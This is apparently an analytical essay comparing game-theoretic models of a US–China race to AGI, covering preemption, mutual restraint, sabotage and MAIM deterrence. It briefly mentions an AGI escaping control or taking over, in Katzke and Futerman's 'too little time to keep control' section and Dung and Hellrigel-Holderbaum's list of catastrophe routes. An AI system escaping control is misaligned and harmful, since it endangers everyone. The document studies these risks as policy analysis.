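Tan is right that the suicide region widens as the catastrophe gets worse, but so does the range in which mutual restraint is stable. If AGI is worth 50 and a catastrophe means a loss of 10, both states would rather race than have no AGI. If the loss is 100, they are in a coordination game. A worse catastrophe also reduces the trust they need. When AGI is worth 6 and the loss is 10, a state should hold back if it sees more than a 25 percent chance that its rival will. When the loss is 100, a chance of just over 2 percent is enough.

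Tan answers a version of this objection when he discusses Abraham and colleagues, who found that a severe enough risk can make restraint stable. He argues that their model covers the period before a race begins, while his assumes that the rival is already accelerating. Most of his conclusion depends on that assumption. He also says that the option to wait is worth almost nothing, but he compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment and leaves valuing that option to later research.

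A better defence of the assumption is that a pause may collapse early if both states expect it to end in a scramble. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10, and both states plan to wait until AGI is worth 12, when deploying it breaks even. Each has an even chance of being first and would lose 5 by being second, so each expects to lose 2.5. A state could do better by deploying when AGI is worth 8, for an expected loss of 2. But if both plan to deploy at 8, each expects to lose 3.5, and deploying at 6 is better, for an expected loss of 3. The planned date keeps getting earlier until AGI is worth only 2, when a state expects to lose 5 whether it is first or second.

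Tan finds a similar weakness in monitoring. As long as inspections show that the rival is far from ready to deploy, a state can wait. When the rival gets close, the state that is behind may rush out an unsafe system before it loses its chance.

This unravelling requires a single, sudden deployment that decides the race. If AGI comes in steps that the other side can see and respond to, a state gains less by speeding up. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose progress brings a shared risk of disaster, and suggest that the model may also fit the United States and China. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops. They do stop if each immediately sees what the other has done, but if detection is slow enough, they may race until disaster strikes. In their later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a high enough risk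 rules out endless racing.

Some of what company leaders say also fits a coordination game. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause that all his competitors were sure to join, and he said he thought he would. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would want to keep going while the others paused. But such statements are easy to make, and Hassabis doesn't speak for a government.

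### If one state's restraint lowers the risk

The catastrophe term can return even if the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose that a rival with nobody to beat takes longer over safety, which raises its control odds from 0.5 to 0.55. Racing now adds 5 percentage points of catastrophe risk, and in a winner-take-all race the preemption threshold becomes:

**V = (I + added catastrophe risk × D) / p**

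The threshold rises from 2 to 3 if the loss from a catastrophe is 10, and to 12 if the loss is 100. This is the saviour premium in reverse, and the cancellation holds only if the risk is exactly the same whoever deploys.

Tan's model itself gives a reason to expect a difference, because control odds in it improve with time spent on safety research. The formula is *p* = 1 − *e*^(−λ*t*), where *t* is that time and λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.1 a year, seven years of research give control odds of about 0.5, and another seven raise them to about 0.75. With a catastrophe cost of 10, an AGI worth 6 would then bring its owner a gain of 1 instead of a loss of 3. A state with no competitor would wait for that gain, so a state that credibly dropped out would make the other one safer.

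How much one company's restraint improves safety is uncertain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that such restraint reduces the total danger much less than a rule binding all companies, because rivals only partly match the slowdown.

Tan's argument amounts to setting the added catastrophe risk in the entry condition at zero, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether a state enters the race. This assumption is reasonable for a small country whose choices don't affect how fast the leaders move, but much less so for the United States and China. American officials cite China as a reason to hurry, so Chinese restraint would remove some of the pressure, though American companies would still be racing one another.

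## The case that states race only while the prize outweighs the risk

The catastrophe does not affect Tan's comparison because he assumes that the rival will deploy AGI in any case. Abraham and colleagues at RAND consider an earlier stage, when both governments are still choosing how fast to go and the size of the danger does affect their choice.

### One choice, made once

In the basic model, two identical countries each choose, at the same moment, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them builds AGI. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. The payoffs depend on four quantities:

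- *A*, the value of being first
- *B*, the value of being second, which is above zero because the second country can use the technology too
- *x*, the slower country's chance of winning when the other accelerates
- *c*, the harm that each country suffers if either of them has accelerated

The harm could come from misuse, loss of control or instability between great powers. The parameter *c* is the expected harm, so a *c* of 20 might represent a 5 percent chance of losing 400.

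If both countries hold back, each expects 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting the first from the second gives what a country gains by breaking a mutual pause:

**Gain from racing alone = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c**

The first term is the improvement in the country's winning odds multiplied by the first-mover advantage. If it exceeds *c*, racing is better even against a rival that holds back, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, they are in a coordination game.

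Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. Racing alone then raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, and being first is worth 80 more than being second, so the first term is 0.2 × 80, or 16. One country's expected payoffs are:

| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| This country races alone | 66 | 56 |
| Both race | 50 | 40 |
| The rival races alone | 34 | 24 |

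When *c* is 10, a country gains 6 by breaking a mutual pause. When *c* is 20, it loses 4, so the pause is stable.

Mutual racing is stable in both columns. A country whose rival is racing gets 16 more by racing too, whatever the value of *c*, because *c* cancels out, as the catastrophe does in Tan's model. A greater danger therefore makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it puts the chance that its rival will hold back above 16/*c*, which is 80 percent when *c* is 20 but only 10 percent when *c* is 160.

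The result also depends on how much speed helps. If racing raised the chance of winning only to 55 percent, the first term would be 4, and a *c* of 10 would be enough for a stable pause. If racing guaranteed victory, the first term would be 40, which is half the first-mover advantage. Restraint is therefore stable whenever *c* exceeds half that advantage, however much speed helps. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's fear of domination would put *B* far below 20 and so enlarge the first-mover advantage. With a *B* of −100, the first term is 40 and a *c* of 20 no longer prevents a prisoner's dilemma.

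*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to expect a prisoner's dilemma anyway. It treats governments as valuing their relative capability above safety, because a rival could dominate them soon while misaligned AI is a more distant threat. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, such governments would act as if *c* were small. That may be how governments think, but this reasoning depends on the catastrophe being distant. If the same AGI could bring defeat or disaster in the same year, governments have less reason to discount the disaster.

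The stability of mutual racing depends on the questionable assumption that two racers are no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game. Suppose one racer imposes a harm of 20 and two racers impose 40. A country would then do better by holding back, whatever its rival did. If the rival raced, the country would get 24 by holding back and 20 by joining in.

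### When AGI may be many years away

In a second version of the model, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds. In each round there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive, in which case both collect the returns from ordinary AI progress. Mutual restraint is stable if:

**return from mutual restraint − return from racing alone > [(1 − p) / p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c]**

If *c* is 10, the last bracket is 6. When *p* is 0.95, the countries collect ordinary returns for 19 rounds on average before AGI arrives. Spread over those rounds, the 6 comes to about 0.32 a round, so restraint is stable if it earns at least 0.32 more per round than racing alone. When *p* is 0.5, the countries collect ordinary returns for only one round on average, so restraint has to earn at least 6 more in that round.

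When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, whether states race depends largely on ordinary returns. These returns can also work against restraint. If racing alone earns 1 more per round than mutual restraint and *p* is 0.95, *c* must exceed 35 for restraint to be stable, compared with 16 in the single-choice game.

Believing that *p* is high differs slightly from believing that AGI is unlikely to be feasible. Any *p* below 1 means that AGI will arrive eventually, and Abraham and colleagues leave for later work the possibility that it never arrives. But for a government planning a few years ahead, the two beliefs have much the same effect.

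The countries can also respond to each other, for example with a grim trigger strategy, in which both hold back until one accelerates and then both race permanently. If ordinary returns are the same at either pace, restraint is stable whenever *c* exceeds (1 − *p*) × 16. When *p* is 0.95, the threshold is 0.8, so a *c* of 10 is more than enough, even though it produced a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose only once. A country that breaks the pause gets a one-round head start, with a 5 percent chance that AGI arrives in that round, and then faces a racing rival and a more dangerous AGI. Restraint would remain stable even if racing earned up to about 0.48 more per round.

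A low chance of success therefore favours restraint if governments can see and respond to each other's moves, and if the gains from developing ordinary AI quickly aren't too large. Whether governments could detect a breach in time is a separate problem.

### Which pace earns more in the meantime

Ordinary returns are much harder to ignore now that OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue than when AGI research earned almost nothing. But a country that holds back can earn money from AI too, so the financial incentive to race depends on how much *more* it would earn by racing, which total revenue doesn't measure.

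Racing plausibly earns more than not racing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, which seems reasonable when customers can switch to a better model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs that favour speed even more. In each round, a player who develops unsafely earns 2.4 against a safe player and 2 against another unsafe one. Two safe players earn 1 each, and a safe player facing an unsafe one earns 0.6. Without any risk of disaster, both players would be better off if both were unsafe than if both were safe.

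The accumulated risk turns this into a dilemma. Over the whole game, two safe players earn 59 each, while two unsafe players each earn 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is better only if the risk is above about 13 percent. The experimenters chose these payoffs, so they are not evidence of what AI development earns, but they show that an unlikely disaster might not outweigh good profits along the way.

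Racing also has costs, including chips and electricity, that could cancel the extra revenue. Abraham and colleagues add that haste could cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows development. They also cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. A country with that strategy could develop advanced models somewhat more slowly and keep most of its returns.

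Ordinary returns probably favour speed for the United States, because its companies sell many of the leading models. The case for speed is weaker for a country that mainly uses AI.

### When a careful state can still win

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a pause by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues reply to such critics that a pause can serve a state's own interests.

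The model has four variables: the capability gap between the states, the winner's advantage, technological uncertainty, and the cost of losing control, which is measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win. The 15 percent risk from racing applies only if the racing state wins. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its system is certain to be safe.

Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes all, and a racer beats a pauser 80 percent of the time. Let *K* be the cost of a catastrophe and let a safe win be worth 1. A state that races alone wins safely with probability 0.8 × 0.85, or 0.68, and causes a catastrophe with probability 0.8 × 0.15, or 0.12. The four cases are:

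| | This state's payoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0% |
| This state races alone | 0.68 − 0.12*K* | 12% |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15*K* | 15% |
| The rival races alone | 0.2 − 0.12*K* | 12% |

Let *K* be the harm from a catastrophe divided by the value of the prize. A mutual pause is stable if 0.5 exceeds 0.68 − 0.12*K*, which requires *K* to be greater than 1.5. Pausing while the rival races is rational if 0.2 − 0.12*K* exceeds 0.425 − 0.15*K*, which requires *K* to be greater than 7.5.

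These thresholds separate three of the paper's four strategic "worlds". Below 1.5 (Preemption), the only stable outcome is a race. Between 1.5 and 7.5 (Trust), the states are in a coordination game. Above 7.5 (Safe Harmony), each state pauses whatever the other does.

Subversion, the fourth world, arises only when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 80 percent of the time if both states moved at the same pace. If the harm from a catastrophe is between 2.4 and 3 times the value of the prize, the leader pauses regardless of what the other state does. The trailing state races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 20 to 50 percent. A leader that slows down for safety may therefore encourage its rival to speed up.

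A low chance of winning discourages racing less here than in the entry condition. A state with only a 2 percent chance of winning would still break a mutual pause if the loss from a catastrophe were less than 3.9 times the value of the prize. Racing costs the state nothing in this model, and the state adds only about one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe because it will probably lose. If it had to pay for chips and data centres, it might well stay out.

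More technological uncertainty widens the range in which pausing is rational, because sacrificing safety then adds less to the chance of winning. At parity, doubling the uncertainty variable from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts a racer's chance of beating a pauser from 82 to 68 percent. The threshold for a stable mutual pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8 times the prize, and the threshold for pausing alone falls from 8.9 to 2.2 times the prize.

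Roussel and colleagues describe this variable as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas, the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100 percent, so somebody always builds it, and the variable affects only each state's odds of winning. Adding a chance that nobody succeeds would leave the thresholds unchanged because, as in the entry condition, it would reduce the expected prize and the expected loss from catastrophe by the same proportion.

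### How much depends on the 15 percent

The 15 percent figure comes from surveys about the overall danger of advanced AI, but the model uses it as the difference in danger between racing and pausing. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, and that an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. None of these figures measures how much of the danger a pause would remove.

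The thresholds change considerably under other assumptions. The following examples keep the states equal and the racer's chance of beating a pauser at 80 percent:

| Risk if a racer wins | Risk if a pauser wins | Mutual pause is stable above | Pausing alone is rational above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 15% | 5% | 2.6 | 11.8 |
| 5% | 0% | 6.5 | 27.5 |
| 30% | 0% | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The 5 percent case is less clear than it looks. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state gains speed in proportion to the safety it gives up. Under their formulas, a racer taking a 5 percent risk would beat a pauser only 61 percent of the time, and the thresholds would be 2.7 and 4.6.

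The size of the catastrophe may matter more than these differences. If the prize is $50 trillion, even a threshold of 27.5 times the prize is $1,375 trillion, or about 11 years of world output. Human extinction would presumably cost more than that. On this model, a government that believed racing carried a 5 percent risk of extinction should pause even if its rival didn't. For smaller disasters, such as a long economic collapse, the exact percentages could determine whether a state should race or pause.

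### Whether governments fear a catastrophe more than they did

Governments act on the risk they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived risk is rising. They cite the March 2023 open letter, with over 30,000 signatures, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In a YouGov poll that year, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. The Biden administration ordered developers to share safety test results in October 2023, and 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park the next month. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

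This is good evidence that concern rose quickly in 2023 and early 2024, but weak evidence of how concerned governments are now. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI plan that July described a race for global dominance. The evidence also provides very little information about what Chinese leaders believe, although a stable mutual pause depends on both governments fearing a catastrophe enough.

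More recent signs of concern come mainly from the industry. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 people signed a 2026 letter urging the US government to support tools for slowing frontier AI development. In September Amodei called for slowing it so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Musk soon supported the idea. Critics warned that government intervention might mostly protect the leading companies from competition. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, 53 percent of respondents in one poll thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday "destroy humanity". That isn't directly comparable with the 43 percent in 2023, because the pollsters asked different questions.

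### When states can sabotage each other

In the models discussed so far, a state can change only its own pace. Root also lets the United States and China sabotage each other. In his simplest game, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

Adding sabotage to Abraham and colleagues' example shows why a large shared danger might not prevent it. Suppose both countries develop AGI at the baseline pace, and sabotage costs 5 but raises the saboteur's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. If neither country sabotages, each expects a payoff of 60. If only one does, it expects 71 and its rival expects 44. If both do, each expects 55. This is a prisoner's dilemma however large *c* is, because neither country has accelerated. The danger of hurrying therefore deters acceleration but not sabotage. If sabotage might start a war, that would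 be a separate reason for restraint.

Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons", which are destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. Each makes the competition worse. By contrast, Abraham and colleagues find that repeated play can support restraint. Repetition helps because a country that cheats now can expect punishment later, but that threat is weaker if a weapon or a first strike could leave the victim unable to respond.

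Root's final version includes the cumulative risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. These risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. He therefore agrees with Abraham and colleagues that shared danger can favour restraint, though in his model it has to overcome stronger incentives to race.

### Why the models disagree with Tan

The models reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about what one state's restraint does to the risk:

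| | Neither state races | One state races | Both states race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | Not considered | Same risk whoever deploys | Same risk whoever deploys |
| Abraham and colleagues | No added harm | Full harm | Full harm |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal states | 0% risk | 12% risk | 15% risk |

In Abraham and colleagues' model, a state can prevent the harm by holding back only if its rival does too. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that holds back reduces the risk even if its rival races, because it still wins a fifth of the time and then builds a safe system. Pausing alone can therefore be rational in their model.

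Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result with a different model. In their model, disaster becomes more likely as the most advanced system gets further ahead of safety research, so a leader that slows down gives safety research time to catch up. In one of their examples, mutual racing is an equilibrium at hazard rates up to 1, and mutual pacing is an equilibrium at rates of 0.5 and above. At a rate of 0.9, if the rival never slows, a leader that slows until the rival draws level loses only about 1.5 percent of its expected profits. Above a rate of 1, racing forever is no longer the best response to a rival that races forever.

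In Roussel and colleagues' model, pausing alone is beneficial only if the pausing state still has a reasonable chance of winning. If a racer beat a pauser 95 percent of the time, pausing alone would be rational only if the loss from a catastrophe were at least 50 times the value of the prize. At 99 percent, the loss would have to be about 277 times the prize. If the racer always won, the risk would be 15 percent whether or not the other state paused, and Tan's cancellation would again apply in full. A mutual pause could still be stable if the loss were more than about 2.3 times the prize, because the state that broke the pause would create the entire 15 percent risk.

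## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

The models so far treat the prize and the danger as separate quantities, so the value of winning can rise while the risk stays the same. Katzke and Futerman argue that the two rise together. They grant the assumptions that would make a state want to race, and conclude from them that racing would endanger the survival the state is trying to protect. They don't estimate how likely superintelligence is to escape control.

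The argument assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. For that to happen, the state's military power would have to jump suddenly, since rivals could keep up with a gradual rise, and it would have to be able to defeat nuclear retaliation. The argument also assumes that states understand these stakes and care most about surviving. Aschenbrenner's case for racing depends on the same two assumptions. A government that only wants better AI for its economy can reject both, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

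### War before anyone wins

If a state expects a rival's AGI project to make its nuclear weapons useless, it has a reason to stop the project first. Katzke and Futerman think China or Russia might prefer a limited strike on American data centres and chip plants, perhaps a cyberattack, to permanent subjection. Good security wouldn't solve the problem. The United States gains no lead if China can steal the research, but China has more reason to attack if it can't.

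A state could avoid this risk if its rivals hadn't noticed what was at stake, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could try to hide the project, but data centres, power use and supply chains are hard to conceal. Or its rivals could hold off because they expected to win, but they would expect that only in a close race.

Besides the two assumptions, this step requires the rival to believe that an attack would work and that the war would stay limited. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, have doubts about both. They add that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a superpower attacking a nuclear-armed state over apparently harmless research. But they expect the danger to grow if one side's systems are visibly improving themselves, and they point out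 that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis because it feared a shift in power.

A race could also lead to war even if nobody believed in superintelligence. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so Rendall and colleagues worry that both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. A country might be quicker to launch if it believed, even falsely, that AI had exposed its submarines.

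### Too little time to keep control

A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman argue that escape is also more likely if the system gives its builder a decisive advantage. A jump in capability sudden enough to leave rivals no time to catch up would also leave engineers little time to check whether their control methods still work.

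This step depends on the jump being sudden. If the advantage grew gradually, engineers would have more time to work, but rivals would see defeat coming and have more time to attack. A defender of racing who assumes faster or slower progress therefore reduces one danger but increases the other.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that haste would damage safety research. A test for dangerous behaviour is useful only if the developer can stop when the result is bad, and a developer in a race may feel unable to stop. Faster development also leaves researchers less time to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it.

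Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems, both to study and to use as assistants, so a slowdown would delay safety research too. This is a good argument against stopping long before dangerous systems exist, but a weaker one against going slowly once they do, because researchers would then have the systems and could use the extra time.

Solving the technical problem would not be enough to prevent catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to catastrophe, only one of which is a takeover by an AGI with the wrong goals. The others include a preventive war and a small group using an obedient AGI to seize power. Avoiding those takes laws and treaties, which AI progress does little to speed up.

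### Power at home

An advantage over foreign armies would also be an advantage over domestic opponents. Katzke and Futerman think an American superintelligence would make a coup much easier for the people in charge of it, who might be one company's executives or a few security officials. A race increases this risk because it encourages secrecy and leaves little time for public debate.

This step assumes that a few people could direct the system without help from the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse. The argument's force also depends on who is deciding. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win to protect democracy, so the prospect of an American dictatorship counts heavily against his plan. The same prospect gives China's leaders much less reason to hold back, and it might even attract a president who expected to control the system.

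### Do these dangers change the game?

Katzke and Futerman give their trust dilemma illustrative payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. A state with those payoffs should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. The gap between 10 and 2 is justified only if the dangers of racing are very large.

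They also describe a case in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, they will build it because that is the smaller risk. They should hold back only if doing so would bring China's chance below 10 percent.

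Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise it twice, first for the risks of racing and then for their doubts that the winner would dominate:

| One state's payoff | Racers' view | With the risks counted | With a smaller prize too |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

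Counting the risks makes mutual racing worse, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Even in the last column, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race.

But most of the risks they list would also threaten a state that raced alone, and the table doesn't reflect this. If those risks cut the lone racer's payoff to 2.5, the state should hold back once it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also acknowledge that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which would strengthen the case for restraint.

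They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue instead that no rival is certain to race, and that a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. This matters most to a state that is unlikely to win, because it may bring forward its own defeat by provoking a stronger rival that was in no hurry.

### The model behind the claim that races erode safety

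Later writers usually cite the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) for this claim. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level.

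A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. The value of a safe AI to the losers depends on "enmity", which measures how bad a rival's success is compared with a disaster. At enmity 1, the two are equally bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that at enmity 0.4, a rival's success is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

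Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader chooses safety level *s* and is ahead of the second team by a lead of *L*. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety level to just below *s* − *L*, which is then roughly its payoff from winning. If it stays second, it gets (1 − enmity) × *s*. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when these are equal:

s − L = (1 − enmity) × s

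Solving for *s* gives the highest safety level the leader can afford:

**Leader's safety level = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1**

A lead of 1 would let the leader take every precaution and still beat a rival that took none. With smaller leads, the risk of disaster is:

| Leader's lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

A state that considers defeat as bad as extinction has an enmity of 1. This belief, which gives states the strongest reason to race, therefore also makes the race more dangerous, much as Katzke and Futerman argue.

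Doubts about whether AGI is feasible don't make the racers more careful, because those doubts reduce the expected prize and the expected harm from a disaster equally, as in the entry condition. Bova and colleagues build on this model and note that their results hold even if developers consider such AI a remote possibility, as long as speed and safety still conflict.

### More teams and better information

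Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what they know. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 2 and enmity is 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the risk because the best two are likely to be closer together. Similarly, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed. But Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and precautions slow them only slightly. In that case, only weak teams skimp on precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win with more rivals.

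*Racing to the Precipice* concludes that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. In its model, complete ignorance is never worse than knowledge, but learning more doesn't always increase the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each also knows the other's.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude nearly the opposite about secrecy. When firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The conclusions differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting, so they can slow down together and speed up again if one cheats. States can adjust too, which makes Fudenberg and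 Koh's model a better guide to whether they should watch each other.

### Short races and long ones

Armstrong's model also leaves out how long the race lasts. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes the race's length in a model where players copy the most successful strategies. Careless players move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

Suppose carelessness makes a player 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is close. The players then do better if everyone is careless than if everyone is safe, as long as the risk of a setback is below 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 percent. But carelessness spreads when the risk is below 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78 percent, because a careless player takes the whole prize from a safe one. When the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, the players end up careless even though they would all do better if everyone were safe.

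If the prize is far away, the returns from each round matter more than the prize. At a setback risk of 60 percent, careless strategies become dominant in short races and safe ones in long races. So races may erode safety less when AGI is distant and more as it gets closer, even though a low chance of success alone makes no difference in Armstrong's model.

There is some evidence that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports how 338 people played a similar game. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, and those who were ahead chose it less. Players also tended to copy an opponent's unsafe move. The experimenters found these patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference. The effect of being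 ahead was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another.

### Can a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner cites the same danger as a reason to race. Rendall and colleagues quote his argument that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can give up part of it to work on safety. Armstrong's formula supports him. At enmity 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 80 to 50 percent. If somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, having a careful state far ahead would be much better than having two states level.

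Such a lead is hard to get. If the rival speeds up in response, both states move faster and the gap may not grow. In October 2026 a Chinese model outscored several of the leading American ones, so neither country seems to have much of a lead. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival is least likely to attack when it thinks it can win the race, and a race that close leaves no safety buffer. A lead large enough to leave time for safety might therefore provoke a war.

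How much a lead improves safety depends on its length. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage of development to about 36 percent of what it would have been, while three months cuts it to about 77 percent. Three laboratories racing at full speed take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At the pace that would be best for all three together, they take 69 months. If only one laboratory kept to that slower pace, it would need a head start of more than four years to beat a rival at full speed, though Gan expects rivals to slow down somewhat in response. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but they suggest that a lead of a few months would not improve safety much.

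A close race isn't always dangerous. Gan argues that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead by hurrying, and all would slow to the pace that is best for the group. In Armstrong's model, evenly matched teams are reckless because dropping precautions can still win them the race. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci point out in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that companies may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experience. Waiting to learn from a rival's accident works only if the follower would survive it.

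The leader also has to be willing to use its lead for safety work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it talks of dominance and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. The companies' record is mixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded its main team for controlling superintelligence in 2024, reportedly without ever giving the team the fifth of the company's computing power that it had been promised.

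In September 2026, the same month that several AI company leaders called for a slowdown, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Audits could still make each system safer. In Gan's scenario, however, a common limit on research speed reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 4 percent, while making every laboratory spend a quarter of its computing power on safety reduces it only to 54 percent. All six signatories are American, so even an accord with a speed limit would not have restricted Chinese developers.

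## The case that threats or bargains can hold states back

Katzke and Futerman list an attack by a frightened rival as one of the dangers of racing. Some strategists think fear of such an attack could stop states from racing at all, and others would rather compensate the likely loser for holding back. In the entry condition, a threat of attack reduces how much racing improves a state's odds of winning, while a bargain reduces the first-mover advantage.

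### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a state whose rival is close to building superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, or endanger everyone if it loses control. Because both outcomes threaten the state's survival, the state will sabotage the project before it is finished, and its rival would do the same in its place. Once both states understand this, neither has much to gain from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction.

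A state might start by secretly sabotaging a rival's training run, then launch open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Climbing this "escalation ladder" one step at a time gives the rival chances to back down.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that today's AI projects are easy to sabotage. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in data centres too big and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

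MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that states threaten to strike before an attack rather than retaliate after one. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such a strike to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Striking beforehand avoids the problem Tan raised, that the loser of an AGI race can't retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

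For the threat to work, a state has to notice a rival's bid in time, recognise that the bid has crossed a known line, be able to stop it, and be able to attack without starting a ruinous war. Critics doubt that states can meet any of these conditions.

### Noticing the bid in time

Hendrycks suggests drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis objects that this is about as late as a rival could react. A recursion might be over before outsiders identified it. And because each new model already helps researchers a little more than the last, a state could approach the line so gradually that no single step would justify an attack.

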